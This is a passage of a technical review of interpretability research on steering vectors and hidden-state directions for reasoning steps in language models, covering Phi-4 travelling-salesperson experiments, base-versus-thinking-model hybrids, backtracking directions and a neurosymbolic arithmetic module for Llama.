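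They also tried tasks with several answers. When the task applied the same operation to every word or rearranged a list, inserting the vector once was sometimes enough to produce all the answers. When each word needed a different operation, the vector typically produced only the first answer. Information about later operations appeared at the commas before those answers, but patching the hidden states at the commas alone did not fully restore the operations.

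Single vectors are therefore best suited to tasks with one operation and one short answer. For a longer procedure, a researcher may have to insert a new vector at the start of every step. Function vectors and task vectors gave similar results in these experiments, including on the counting tasks, so the difference between adding a vector and replacing the state does not explain these limits.

### Finding reasoning steps in Phi-4

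Lippl and colleagues extended the method from single-word answers to written reasoning. They studied Phi-4, a Microsoft model, working on the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city once.

One of their prompts has six cities. The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple way to build a route: always go to the closest city not yet visited. Starting from city 0, the route goes to city 5 (distance 37), then to 4 (26), 1 (28), 3 (27) and 2 (32), and back to 0 (45), for a total of 195. This happens to be the shortest of the 60 possible round trips. In other problems the rule can produce a poor route, because choosing the closest city each time can leave long distances to cover later.

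The researchers call small operations of this kind "algorithmic primitives". They turned them into vectors in four steps:

1. **Clustering.** They ran written solutions through Phi-4 and sorted the hidden states of all tokens at layer 17 into 50 clusters. The algorithm, k-means, assigns each state to the nearest of 50 centres, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats.
2. **Labelling.** They read the text around the tokens in each cluster and named its apparent role. GPT-4o produced labels as well, which mostly agreed with theirs.
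3. **Averaging.** For each cluster they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens. These heads, about 2% of the 1,600 in the model, had the largest effects on six simple word tasks, such as antonyms and past tenses.
4. **Injection.** They multiplied the resulting vector by a strength α and added it to the hidden states at one layer while Phi-4 wrote its solution.

Unlike DAS, the clustering doesn't require a hypothesis about the algorithm. But a cluster can form around anything that makes hidden states similar. In the main set of solutions, 46 clusters occurred often enough to label, and an automatic sorting attributed eight of them to linguistic patterns, such as punctuation and city names. Judging by their labels, several of the other 38 also consist largely of plus signs or the arrows between cities.

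The tokens in a cluster can be a poor guide to its role. One cluster contained mostly the total distance at the end of a route, which suggests a vector for sums. But the next sentence usually checked or compared the route, so Lippl and colleagues predicted that the vector would cause more checking. At the best setting, the vector raised the number of verification words to more than seven times its normal level.

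### What the vectors changed

The next table shows how three vectors affected the behaviour each should promote. In these runs, Phi-4's answer already contained some randomly generated routes when the injection began.

| Vector | Measure | Best setting | Best setting, less token control | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the rule | +56% | +33 | +1% |
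| Path generation | Number of different valid routes | +144% | +74 | +58% |
| Distance | Tokens before the first sum of distances | −87% | −45 | −86% |

Lippl and colleagues chose the "best setting" by trying six layers and several strengths and keeping the largest effect, so the numbers in that column are somewhat optimistic. With one fixed setting for all vectors, the distance vector worked as well as before and the path vector worked less well. The nearest-neighbour vector had almost no effect, which they attribute to it working better at earlier layers. The verification vectors also failed at the fixed setting. One left the number of verification words about the same, and the other lowered it by 26%.

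The token control measures how much of each vector's effect could come from making "nearest" or "+" more likely as the next word, without changing any reasoning. Lippl and colleagues added each vector just before the unembedding matrix, where no layer can process it and it can only change the scores of tokens. This reproduced between 40 and 50% of the effect of the three vectors, so the rest must depend on later layers.

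A second control supports the same conclusion for most vectors. The researchers built substitutes that contained only the information in the 100 tokens a vector promotes most strongly. The substitute for the nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of such routes by 21%, compared with 56% for the original. But the substitute for the distance vector had most of the original's effect (−72%), and one for a verification vector produced even more comparison words than the original. It is therefore hard to tell whether some of these vectors add an operation or just a preference for certain words.

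The vectors had large side effects. At the setting that worked best for its own purpose, the distance vector made Phi-4 start adding up distances very early but stop proposing routes, so the number of new valid routes fell by 100%. The path vector made nearest-neighbour routes 41% less common. Other side effects followed the usual order of the steps. Phi-4 normally computes distances after choosing a route, and the nearest-neighbour vector made it compute them sooner. The distance vector, at its own best setting, did not lead to more nearest-neighbour routes.

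Adding the distance vector can induce Phi-4 to compute a distance. When Lippl and colleagues subtracted the vector instead, Phi-4 became less likely to do so.

None of these measures is the length of the route that Phi-4 finally chose. In runs that started from the prompt alone, generation ended after 500 tokens, which was often too early for a full answer. Lippl and colleagues checked that a vector for giving the final answer led to properly formatted, valid routes, and such answers arrived 62% sooner. But a valid route that arrives sooner can still be a longer one. The experiments with Phi-4 therefore show that the vectors changed its behaviour, but not that they improved its solutions. The exception is the puzzle with paths and rewards, where the sum of two vectors made the right answer more likely.

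### Transfer between tasks

If a vector represents an operation, it should work in another setting. In the best test of this, the researchers extracted one vector from short examples of naming the first letter or number in a path, and another from examples of naming the last. They let Phi-4 write a route partway through a travelling-salesperson solution, then injected one of the vectors at layer 17 and generated 20 more tokens. The "first" vector made Phi-4 mention the first city significantly more often (p < 10⁻⁶), and the "last" vector did the same for the last city. Neither significantly increased mentions of the other city. A general disturbance would not explain this difference, since both vectors came from similar prompts.

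A second test used four vectors from solutions to AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The vectors were labelled equation solving, verification, spatial reasoning and planning the final answer. Injecting each one during travelling-salesperson problems led to more routes and a larger share of nearest-neighbour routes.

This transfer is less specific. There is no obvious reason for a vector for solving equations to promote the nearest-neighbour rule, yet it had much the same effect as the vector for spatial reasoning. All four vectors might push Phi-4 towards a more deliberate style of writing. Lippl and colleagues note that the changes resemble the behaviour of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further on reasoning, which tends to start from a nearest-neighbour route and then improve it. Ordinary Phi-4 more often lists every route or guesses. Hybrid models are designed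 to exploit such differences by giving a base model the steps of a trained one.

### Solutions as paths through the hidden states

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows the hidden state through a whole solution, step by step, whereas the clusters in Phi-4 classify individual tokens. The researchers had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker and the final answer.

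Linear classifiers could tell from these states which step came next. They recognised step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, but recognising step 5 required deeper layers. The pattern was already present in the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Classifiers trained on one version of the model were usually more than 90% accurate on the others, so later training seems to have preserved most of the pattern.

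But a step's number does not identify its operation, since step 3 may be an addition in one problem and a division in another. The model also has to represent the number to write it, and later steps come after more text. Sun and colleagues ruled out the marker as the full explanation by testing the classifiers on solutions without "Step" markers. The classifiers still reached at least 84% accuracy at the best layers. Progress through the solution is harder to separate from text length this way.

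The states also contain information about errors. Early in a solution, they moved about equally far between steps in right and wrong attempts. Between the last step and the answer, the average distance was 115 for right solutions and 102 for wrong ones. A classifier trained on these late states scored a right solution above a wrong one about 85% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier given only the number of steps. The first classifier's rate fell to 73% on harder mathematics problems and to 60% when the same school problems came without a fixed format. It had apparently learned signs of error specific to one kind of problem and answer.

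Sun and colleagues then used the path to correct solutions:

1. They averaged the states of right solutions at each step, after compressing them with PCA. The average μⱼ is the "ideal" state for step j.
2. During a new solution, they compared the current compressed state zⱼ with μⱼ.
3. If the distance ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖, or the sum of such distances over earlier steps, exceeded a threshold, they moved the state towards μⱼ.

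The size and direction of the correction depend on the current state, so it is more like feedback control than a function vector. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The gains amount to 13 more correct answers out of 171 and five more out of 65, so they rest on few problems.

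The edit probably returns the model to a condition in which its own layers work better. It supplies no missing fact or operation, and the ideal state is an average over problems with different numbers and calculations, so that state is unlikely to contain the right result for a particular problem.

A simpler vector in the same study controls when the model stops. It is the average difference between the state before the final answer and the states before the steps. Adding it shortened solutions and subtracting it lengthened them. At strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, but above 0.8 the model began to repeat itself. Subtracting a version derived from school problems raised accuracy on harder mathematics from 36.4% to 38.2%, which is nine more correct answers out of 500.

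### Deduction, recall and arithmetic as directions

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, looked for the operations themselves. They adapted eight categories from George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*, including breaking a problem into parts, recalling a formula, deduction, algebra and arithmetic. GPT-5 split solutions written by three open models into passages and labelled each one. Its labels matched the human annotators' majority label for 76% of a sample of 84 passages.

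They first transformed the hidden states with PCA and with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. For each operation, they then took the average state of its passages, subtracted the average of all the others and scaled the result to length one to get the operation's vector. The dot product of a new state with this vector measures how well the state fits the operation.

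They compared this score with two simpler ways to recognise the operation. The numbers give the probability that a passage with the operation scores higher than one without it, averaged over the eight operations, so 0.50 is chance:

| Model | Position in the solution | Words of the passage | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The words alone are a good guide to the operation, since a passage full of digits is probably arithmetic, but the hidden states contain more information. They separated the operations even among passages from similar positions in the solution, which addresses the problem of length that Sun and colleagues' step numbers leave open. The separation was clearest in the middle layers, where even the same word had different states depending on whether it occurred in, for example, a deduction or a calculation.

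Part of this extra information comes from earlier text, which the word-based classifier does not use. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the token's score for the right operation fell. The model's state at the start of a new operation therefore depends on what it has just written, much as the state before an answer depends on the examples in a prompt.

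Jeong and colleagues did not add their vectors to hidden states, so it is still unknown whether the "recall" direction would make a model recall a formula. Clear separation does not guarantee that it would, since Gemma3-4B responded weakly to steering with logical operations that were well separated.

The directions seem to depend little on whether the model gets the operation right. In failed solutions by Qwen3-8B, recognition with the vectors scored 0.96 on passages with factual errors and 0.97 on passages without them. A model that makes a mistake in arithmetic is still in a state that looks like arithmetic, so even if adding such a vector reliably started a calculation, the result could be wrong.

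## Giving a base model the reasoning steps of a trained one

Jeong and colleagues could recognise deduction, recall and arithmetic in hidden states, but did not add the corresponding vectors to a model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) added such vectors to a base model in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The base model, which has no training in reasoning, generates the solution, and a related model trained to reason determines when to add a vector and which one. This hybrid closed most of the performance gap between the two models when the trained one had learned by reinforcement, but little of it when the trained one had learned by imitation.

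### Base models, thinking models and the difference between them

A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A thinking model is a base model that, after further training, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often checking its work and changing its approach. There are two common ways to train one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The model learns only from text it has written itself. In distillation, a smaller model learns to predict a stronger model's solutions token by token, so it can pick up knowledge and stylistic habits that it would not have produced on its own.

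The final version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (ICML 2026) covers nine pairs of a base model and a thinking model. Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation and one with both. The paper's method, constructive model diffing, is an attempt to rebuild the difference between two models from interpretable parts: a set of vectors that each start one kind of reasoning step, and a classifier that determines when to use each vector.

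### Sorting sentences with a sparse autoencoder

To find the kinds of step, Venhoff and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a hidden state x by a list z of mostly inactive features and then reconstructs the state from the list:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b₁))

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The matrix W₁ gives each feature a score for the state x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖².

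Most SAEs have many more features than the state has entries, so that each feature can represent something narrow. Venhoff and colleagues instead tried only 5 to 50 features, with k = 3. An SAE this small mainly sorts its inputs into groups. If five features score 0.1, 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9, it keeps the three highest scores (2.0, 1.5 and 0.9) and puts the input in the second group, because the second feature scored highest.

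The thinking models answered 12,102 questions on many subjects, which gave 430,122 sentences. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence and used these averages as the inputs. For the hybrids, they chose 5 to 15 features per model. OpenAI's o4-mini then read examples from each group and named it. The groups for one model with 7 billion parameters include "Listing Given Data", "Recalling Standard Equations" and "Conclusion Statements".

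Some groups reflect the subject more than the operation. "Issue Spotting", for example, consists of legal arguments. When a person named 15 groups without seeing o4-mini's names, eight of the person's names matched o4-mini's, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to name the topic, such as "Calculate physical properties", where o4-mini had written "Applying Known Formulas".

The evidence that the groups are stable is also mixed. Training the same SAE from five random starting points gave similar features, with 93% matching at a cosine similarity above 0.7. But Venhoff and colleagues also report that features within one SAE usually had similarities near 1 to each other, so they had a language model compare the groups' descriptions to judge whether the groups were distinct. If the features in this SAE are also that similar to each other, a match above 0.7 is weak evidence that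 the groups are stable.

### One vector for each kind of step

The SAE's directions only describe how states vary, so Venhoff and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors in the base model, called category vectors:

1. The thinking model solves 9,794 questions, about half of them from a collection of competition mathematics.
2. The base model reads each solution. At every token, the researchers check whether its most probable next token is the one the thinking model wrote.
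3. Where the two differ, the SAE reads the thinking model's hidden state, and the strongest feature gives the category c.
4. An optimiser adjusts the vectors so that the base model, with the right one added, becomes more likely to produce the thinking model's token.

The edit has the form

h′ = h + α(h, c)·v_c

where h is the base model's hidden state, v_c is the vector for category c, and α is a strength that a small trained network computes from h. The base model's own weights stay fixed. Unlike the primitive vectors in Phi-4, which were averages, these vectors come from direct optimisation of the output. The researchers trained three sets for each pair of models and kept the one that worked best on 788 separate questions.

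The hybrid uses the same rule to generate text. Both models process the text so far, and if they have the same most probable next token, the hybrid keeps it. Otherwise, the SAE picks a category based on the thinking model's hidden state, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added to its own hidden state.

One problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid, which received a vector at about 12% of its tokens, first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the right answer, 17.

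### Strong results after reinforcement learning, weak ones after distillation

The tests used three sets of mathematics questions: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems), and 1,000 more questions from the same source as MATH500. None of the questions appeared in the training set. The next table gives the share of tokens at which each hybrid received a vector, the category it used most on MATH500, and that category's share of the edits.

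| Base model | Thinking model | Tokens steered | Most frequent category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 5–7% | Algebraic manipulation (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 5–9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 6–7% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 12% | Performing calculations (37%) |
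| *Distillation* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill 1.5B | 12–16% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill 8B | 13–18% | Restating the question (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill 14B | 13–15% | Problem restatement (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill 32B | 23–24% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| *Both* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 22–29% | Arithmetic computation (27%) |

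Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the share of the gap that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

If the base model scores 60%, the thinking model 80% and the hybrid 75%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap between the other two. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. In the first version of the study, from 2025, one hybrid recovered 82% of a gap of 2.2 points.

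The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% figure seems to include QwQ-32B, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%.

The contrast fits what is known about the two kinds of training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of models before and after training. One form of reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another at more than 98%. Training on example solutions changed them at many more positions. Fifteen vectors can't easily reproduce a change that affects so much of the text. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, the table shows that 82% of the hybrid's edits were used to restate the problem.

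The first version suggested that distillation, too, might mainly teach a model when to use abilities it already has. The 11% counts against this, but the first version reported recoveries of 57% and 60% on MATH500 for the two largest distilled pairs. It used a different prompt and a different way of training and choosing the vectors, so the result for distilled models depends heavily on the set-up.

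### What random and mismatched vectors achieve

If the categories matter, the wrong vector should help less than the right one. In the first version, Venhoff and colleagues tested this on MATH500 with a hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The hybrid also had a general vector, trained on random passages written by the thinking model to capture what they have in common, such as writing in the first person.

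| Vectors added | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and vectors of randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and vectors of the right categories | 84.4% | 91% |
| None (thinking model) | 86.4% | 100% |

Random vectors barely helped, and trained vectors for the wrong kind of step helped only slightly more. The hybrid solved 33 more of the 500 problems with the right categories than with random ones. Matching the vector to the kind of step therefore matters, but it accounts for only about a third of the gap. The general vector, which does not depend on the kind of step, accounts for well over half.

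Even the 58% may not be due to the general vector alone. In this version, the hybrid produced candidate tokens at several steering strengths and kept the one to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. This selection can improve the text regardless of what the vectors contain.

The final version trains category vectors without a separate general one, so each category vector may now produce part of the general vector's effect. The prompts also differ. The base model and the hybrid get only the question, while the thinking model also gets an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose this so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. But a better prompt for the base model might also close some of the gap that the vectors close.

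### Did the base model already have the steps?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms from ordinary text, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the models when to use them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), repeats this conclusion as one of its main points.

The best argument that the base model works out the answers itself is that the thinking model's choice of category provides so little information. A choice among 15 categories carries at most four bits, whereas naming one of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary could carry about 17. A vector for calculation can push the base model to write a number, but it can't contain the right number for each of hundreds of problems, so the base model has to work those out.

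But the thinking model contributes more than the categories. It also checks every token and flags each point where the base model is about to depart from what a better model would write. "No weight updates" is true only of the base model, because the vectors and the network that sets their strength were trained on thousands of the thinking model's solutions. For Qwen2.5-32B, whose states have 5,120 entries, the first layer of that network alone has about 2.6 million adjustable numbers.

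Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much such a signal can be worth without any vectors. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they let the base model write, and copied the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Simpler interventions recovered less:

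| What the researchers changed in the base model's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| First word is "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at every disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The method in the third row is a useful baseline for the hybrid. It recovers half the gain using the trained model only to locate disagreements, along with one fixed opening word. The category vectors' 76% is less impressive compared with that half than with zero, although the two studies used different models and problems.

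Zhang and colleagues also examined the copied tokens in 38 solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were words that open a passage or signal a pause or second look, such as "Wait". These results don't fit well with the idea that training mainly adds a few recognisable steps at the right moments. They found that the base model's own confidence already indicates where reinforcement learning changes its predictions most, but choosing the right token there remains hard.

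They did not directly test the claim about timing. They suggest keeping only the reflective words at the positions the trained model chooses and comparing the result with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

In another of their results, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 61.4%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Still, the base model can evidently solve many problems it usually fails, as we would expect if training mostly changes how often it uses its abilities.

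### Backtracking as a direction in distilled models

Three studies that began in 2025 address individual questions that the hybrid combines. One is whether a behaviour corresponds to a direction at all. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, using three distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The behaviours they studied included expressing uncertainty and backtracking, in which a model abandons its approach and tries another.

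GPT-4o labelled these behaviours in solutions to 500 tasks. The researchers built a steering vector for each behaviour from the usual difference of averages, here between the labelled passages (each including the token just before it) and all the text. To choose a layer, they estimated each vector's effect on the next-token prediction with the same first-order approximation that Tanyel and Ayvaz used, which avoids a new forward pass for every candidate. The middle layers had the largest effects, apart from some very early layers that mostly encode the tokens themselves.

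On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty made that behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The study did not measure whether the answers improved. It also tested only models that already backtracked, so it does not show what a base model already contains.

### A signal that the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for backtracking in the base model. They had the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B write solutions, then ran both that model and the original Llama on those solutions. From each model they computed a vector for backtracking at layer 10. The states that worked best came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

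The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The researchers added each to both models and counted the words "wait" and "hmm":

| | Added to the base model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Vector from the distilled model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

In the distilled model, the vector from the base model worked about as well as the distilled model's own vector. It had a much larger effect than vectors for deduction or for setting up a problem, and it did not directly promote the word "wait". Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, but by a smaller amount.

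The base model therefore has a direction related to backtracking, but does not backtrack in response to it. Ward and colleagues infer that training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. In this case, training changed more than the timing, because supplying the signal at the right moment would not be enough. The hybrid's vectors might still work where this one fails, since they are trained to produce the thinking model's tokens. But for the same pair of models, the first version of the hybrid recovered only 3.5% of the gap on MATH500.

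Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models, and the direction they found is at most part of the mechanism behind backtracking. It was active throughout most of the text, including where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes absent where the model did backtrack.

### One vector at every token

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, removed the thinking model altogether. They added a single vector at one layer, the same at every token, and trained only this vector by reinforcement learning. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions. Training changed the vector to make solutions with an above-average reward more likely. These are average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems:

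| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, sampling at random from its predictions | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Unedited, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights trained | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Sinii and colleagues sampled at random when they tested the trained versions, so the first row is their baseline. A single vector recovered 87 to 88% of the gain from full training in both models. But always taking the most probable token gives Llama two thirds of that gain without any training. It gives Qwen about a third, and the vector adds 15 points beyond that.

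A single vector contains only a few thousand numbers, far too few to hold the knowledge needed for competition mathematics, and no other model supplies a signal while Qwen generates text. The result is therefore better evidence than the hybrid's that the model already had much of the ability it needed, although Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

The same result raises a problem for the second half of the claim, that training teaches when to use each step. A constant vector has no information about timing, so any variation from one token to the next must come from Qwen's own layers. The same is true of the hybrid's general vector.

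Like the vectors in the token control for Phi-4, a vector in Qwen's last layer can only change token scores. It raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, mainly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the solution. When Sinii and colleagues used no vector and put "To" at the end of the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that improvement.

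## Running an arithmetic program on a hidden state

The hybrid's vectors worked when the base model could already carry out the steps they triggered. Llama 3.1 8B almost never multiplies two three-digit numbers correctly in a single forward pass, so a vector that only triggers multiplication would help little. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, use an ordinary computer program for the calculation. Their system reads the numbers and the operation from a hidden state, runs the program, and writes the result back into the same state.

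### Packing a question into one vector

The system uses a vector symbolic algebra (VSA) to translate between the hidden state and the program. A VSA builds structured descriptions out of vectors that all have the same length. The version used here dates from work by Tony Plate in the 1990s and has three operations:

- **Bundling** adds vectors together to represent a set.
- **Binding** turns two vectors into a third that represents the pair, such as "tens" and 4.
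- **Similarity** compares two vectors by their dot product.

Binding works by circular convolution, written ⊛. For vectors with three entries, z = x ⊛ y means

z₁ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂

z₂ = x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₃y₃

z₃ = x₁y₃ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₁

Every entry of x is multiplied by every entry of y, as in a tensor product, but the nine products are added into three sums instead of being kept as a 3 × 3 matrix, so the result has the same length as x and y. Dhanraj and Eliasmith's vectors have 2,048 entries, and a tensor product of two of them would have about 4.2 million.

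Let x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (0, 1, 0). Since only y₂ is non-zero, binding x with y moves every entry of x one place to the right and wraps the last entry around to the front, so x ⊛ y = (3, 1, 2). Binding the result with the pseudo-inverse of y undoes this. The pseudo-inverse keeps the first entry of y and reverses the order of the others, which gives (0, 0, 1). Binding (3, 1, 2) with it moves the entries two more places and restores (1, 2, 3).

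Unbinding is exact in this example because y only shifts entries. With most vectors, unbinding gives an approximation, so the system compares the result with each candidate vector and picks the most similar.

If each word or digit stands for a vector, the number 842 becomes

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

The question "What is 842 mod 910?" asks for the remainder after dividing 842 by 910. Its vector is

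first ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2)
+ second ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0)
+ type ⊛ modulo

Unbinding "second" and then "hundreds" gives roughly the vector for 9, plus leftovers from the other six terms. The leftovers interfere little, because the dot product of two random unit vectors with 2,048 entries is typically about 0.02, positive or negative.

The digit vectors are built by binding the vector for 1 with itself. The vector for 3, for example, is 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1. Binding the vectors for 2 and 3 therefore gives the vector for 5, so some arithmetic could be done within the algebra. Dhanraj and Eliasmith use the algebra only as a format and do the arithmetic in Python.

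### From layer 17 to the answer

Each question contains two random numbers from 0 to 999 and one operation. Llama's tokenizer turns a number of up to three digits into a single token. The researchers kept only the last three digits of longer results, so the answer is also one token.

After two solved examples of the same kind, a prompt might ask "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?" The product is 141,664, so the right answer is 664. (The paper uses this example but prints the answer as 816.) The system should handle it as follows:

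1. Llama processes the prompt up to layer 17, where the system takes the hidden state h of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A linear encoder, which is a single trained matrix, converts h into a VSA vector.
3. The system unbinds "type" and finds that the result is closest to multiplication. The "mod 1000" belongs to this type and does not count as a third number.
4. It unbinds the six digits: 9, 3 and 2 for the first number, and 1, 5 and 2 for the second.
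5. The Python function for multiplication returns 664.
6. The system builds the vector hundreds ⊛ 6 + tens ⊛ 6 + ones ⊛ 4, and a linear decoder D converts it into 4,096 numbers.
7. The new state is an even mixture of the old one and the decoder's output, and Llama finishes its forward pass from there:

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5D(result)

The researchers chose layer 17 because the encoder was most accurate there. In earlier layers, attention has not yet moved enough information about the question into the last token's state. They suggest that in later layers, other computations make the question less prominent.

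They trained the encoder to produce the correct VSA vector for each training question. The decoder needed two rounds of training. In the first, it learned to reverse the encoder by reconstructing Llama's hidden states from VSA vectors. Those vectors described questions, but in step 6 the decoder receives one that describes an answer. The layers after layer 17 normally work on a state that describes the question, so a state that describes the answer can disrupt them.

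In the second round, the researchers therefore ran the whole model with the edit in place and adjusted the decoder to make the correct answer more likely. This cross-entropy objective also inflates the effects of DAS, so the decoder's success doesn't show how Llama itself would represent a result at layer 17.

### Keeping the program away from other questions

The system also has to recognise questions for which it has no program, so it edits the hidden state only if the similarity in step 3 exceeds 0.8. For "What is 920 mod 895?", the similarity to modulo was 1.03, and the similarities to the other seven types were between −0.07 and 0.07.

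The researchers left addition and integer division out of the training and gave the system no programs for them. For an integer division question, the best match was again modulo, but with a similarity of only 0.57. The system then leaves the state unchanged, and Llama answers by itself. Questions about philosophy, history, technology and other non-mathematical subjects also stayed below 0.8.

### Accuracy with and without the program

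The published version reports these accuracies, in percent. Bitwise operations write both numbers in binary and combine them digit by digit.

| Problem | Llama alone | Chain of thought | LoRA | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 | 98.7 |
| Multiplication | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 95.6 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 | 94.2 |
| Least common multiple | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 87.3 |
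| Square modulo (x² mod y) | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 | 58.9 |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 91.2 |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 99.4 |
| Bitwise OR | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97.6 |
| Addition (untrained) | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 98.2 |
| Integer division (untrained) | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 97.4 |

The results were similar in the first version, Dhanraj and Eliasmith's *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (2025). Multiplication reached 97.5% with the program, compared with 0% for Llama alone and 20% with chain of thought. Square modulo was again the weakest, at 65.3%. Addition, which the system was not trained on, scored 99.7% with the system and 100% without it.

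If the system never edited the state on untrained problems, it would give the same answers as Llama on them. The small loss on addition could mean that it sometimes edits the state on these problems. But integer division improved by 2.2 points in the published version, and a program for some other operation can hardly explain that gain. The tests may have used different questions.

The paper's headline figure is that the system solved 15.4 times as many problems as chain of thought and LoRA. This is an average of ratios, so a few very low baselines dominate it. On bitwise XOR, for example, the system's 99.4% is about 90 times the baseline's 1.1%. Averaged over the eight trained problem types, accuracy with the program was 90%, about three times the 31% with chain of thought and a little over four times the 21% with LoRA. Llama alone scored 18%.

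### Two weak baselines

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction made from two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers.

Dhanraj and Eliasmith used a rank of 2,048 to match the number of trainable parameters in their encoder and decoder. At that rank, A and B together have as many numbers as the full matrix. They mixed the module's output in equal parts with the hidden state at the same layer. They trained the module for one pass through the data, whereas the encoder and decoder had 1,000 passes before the decoder's final round.

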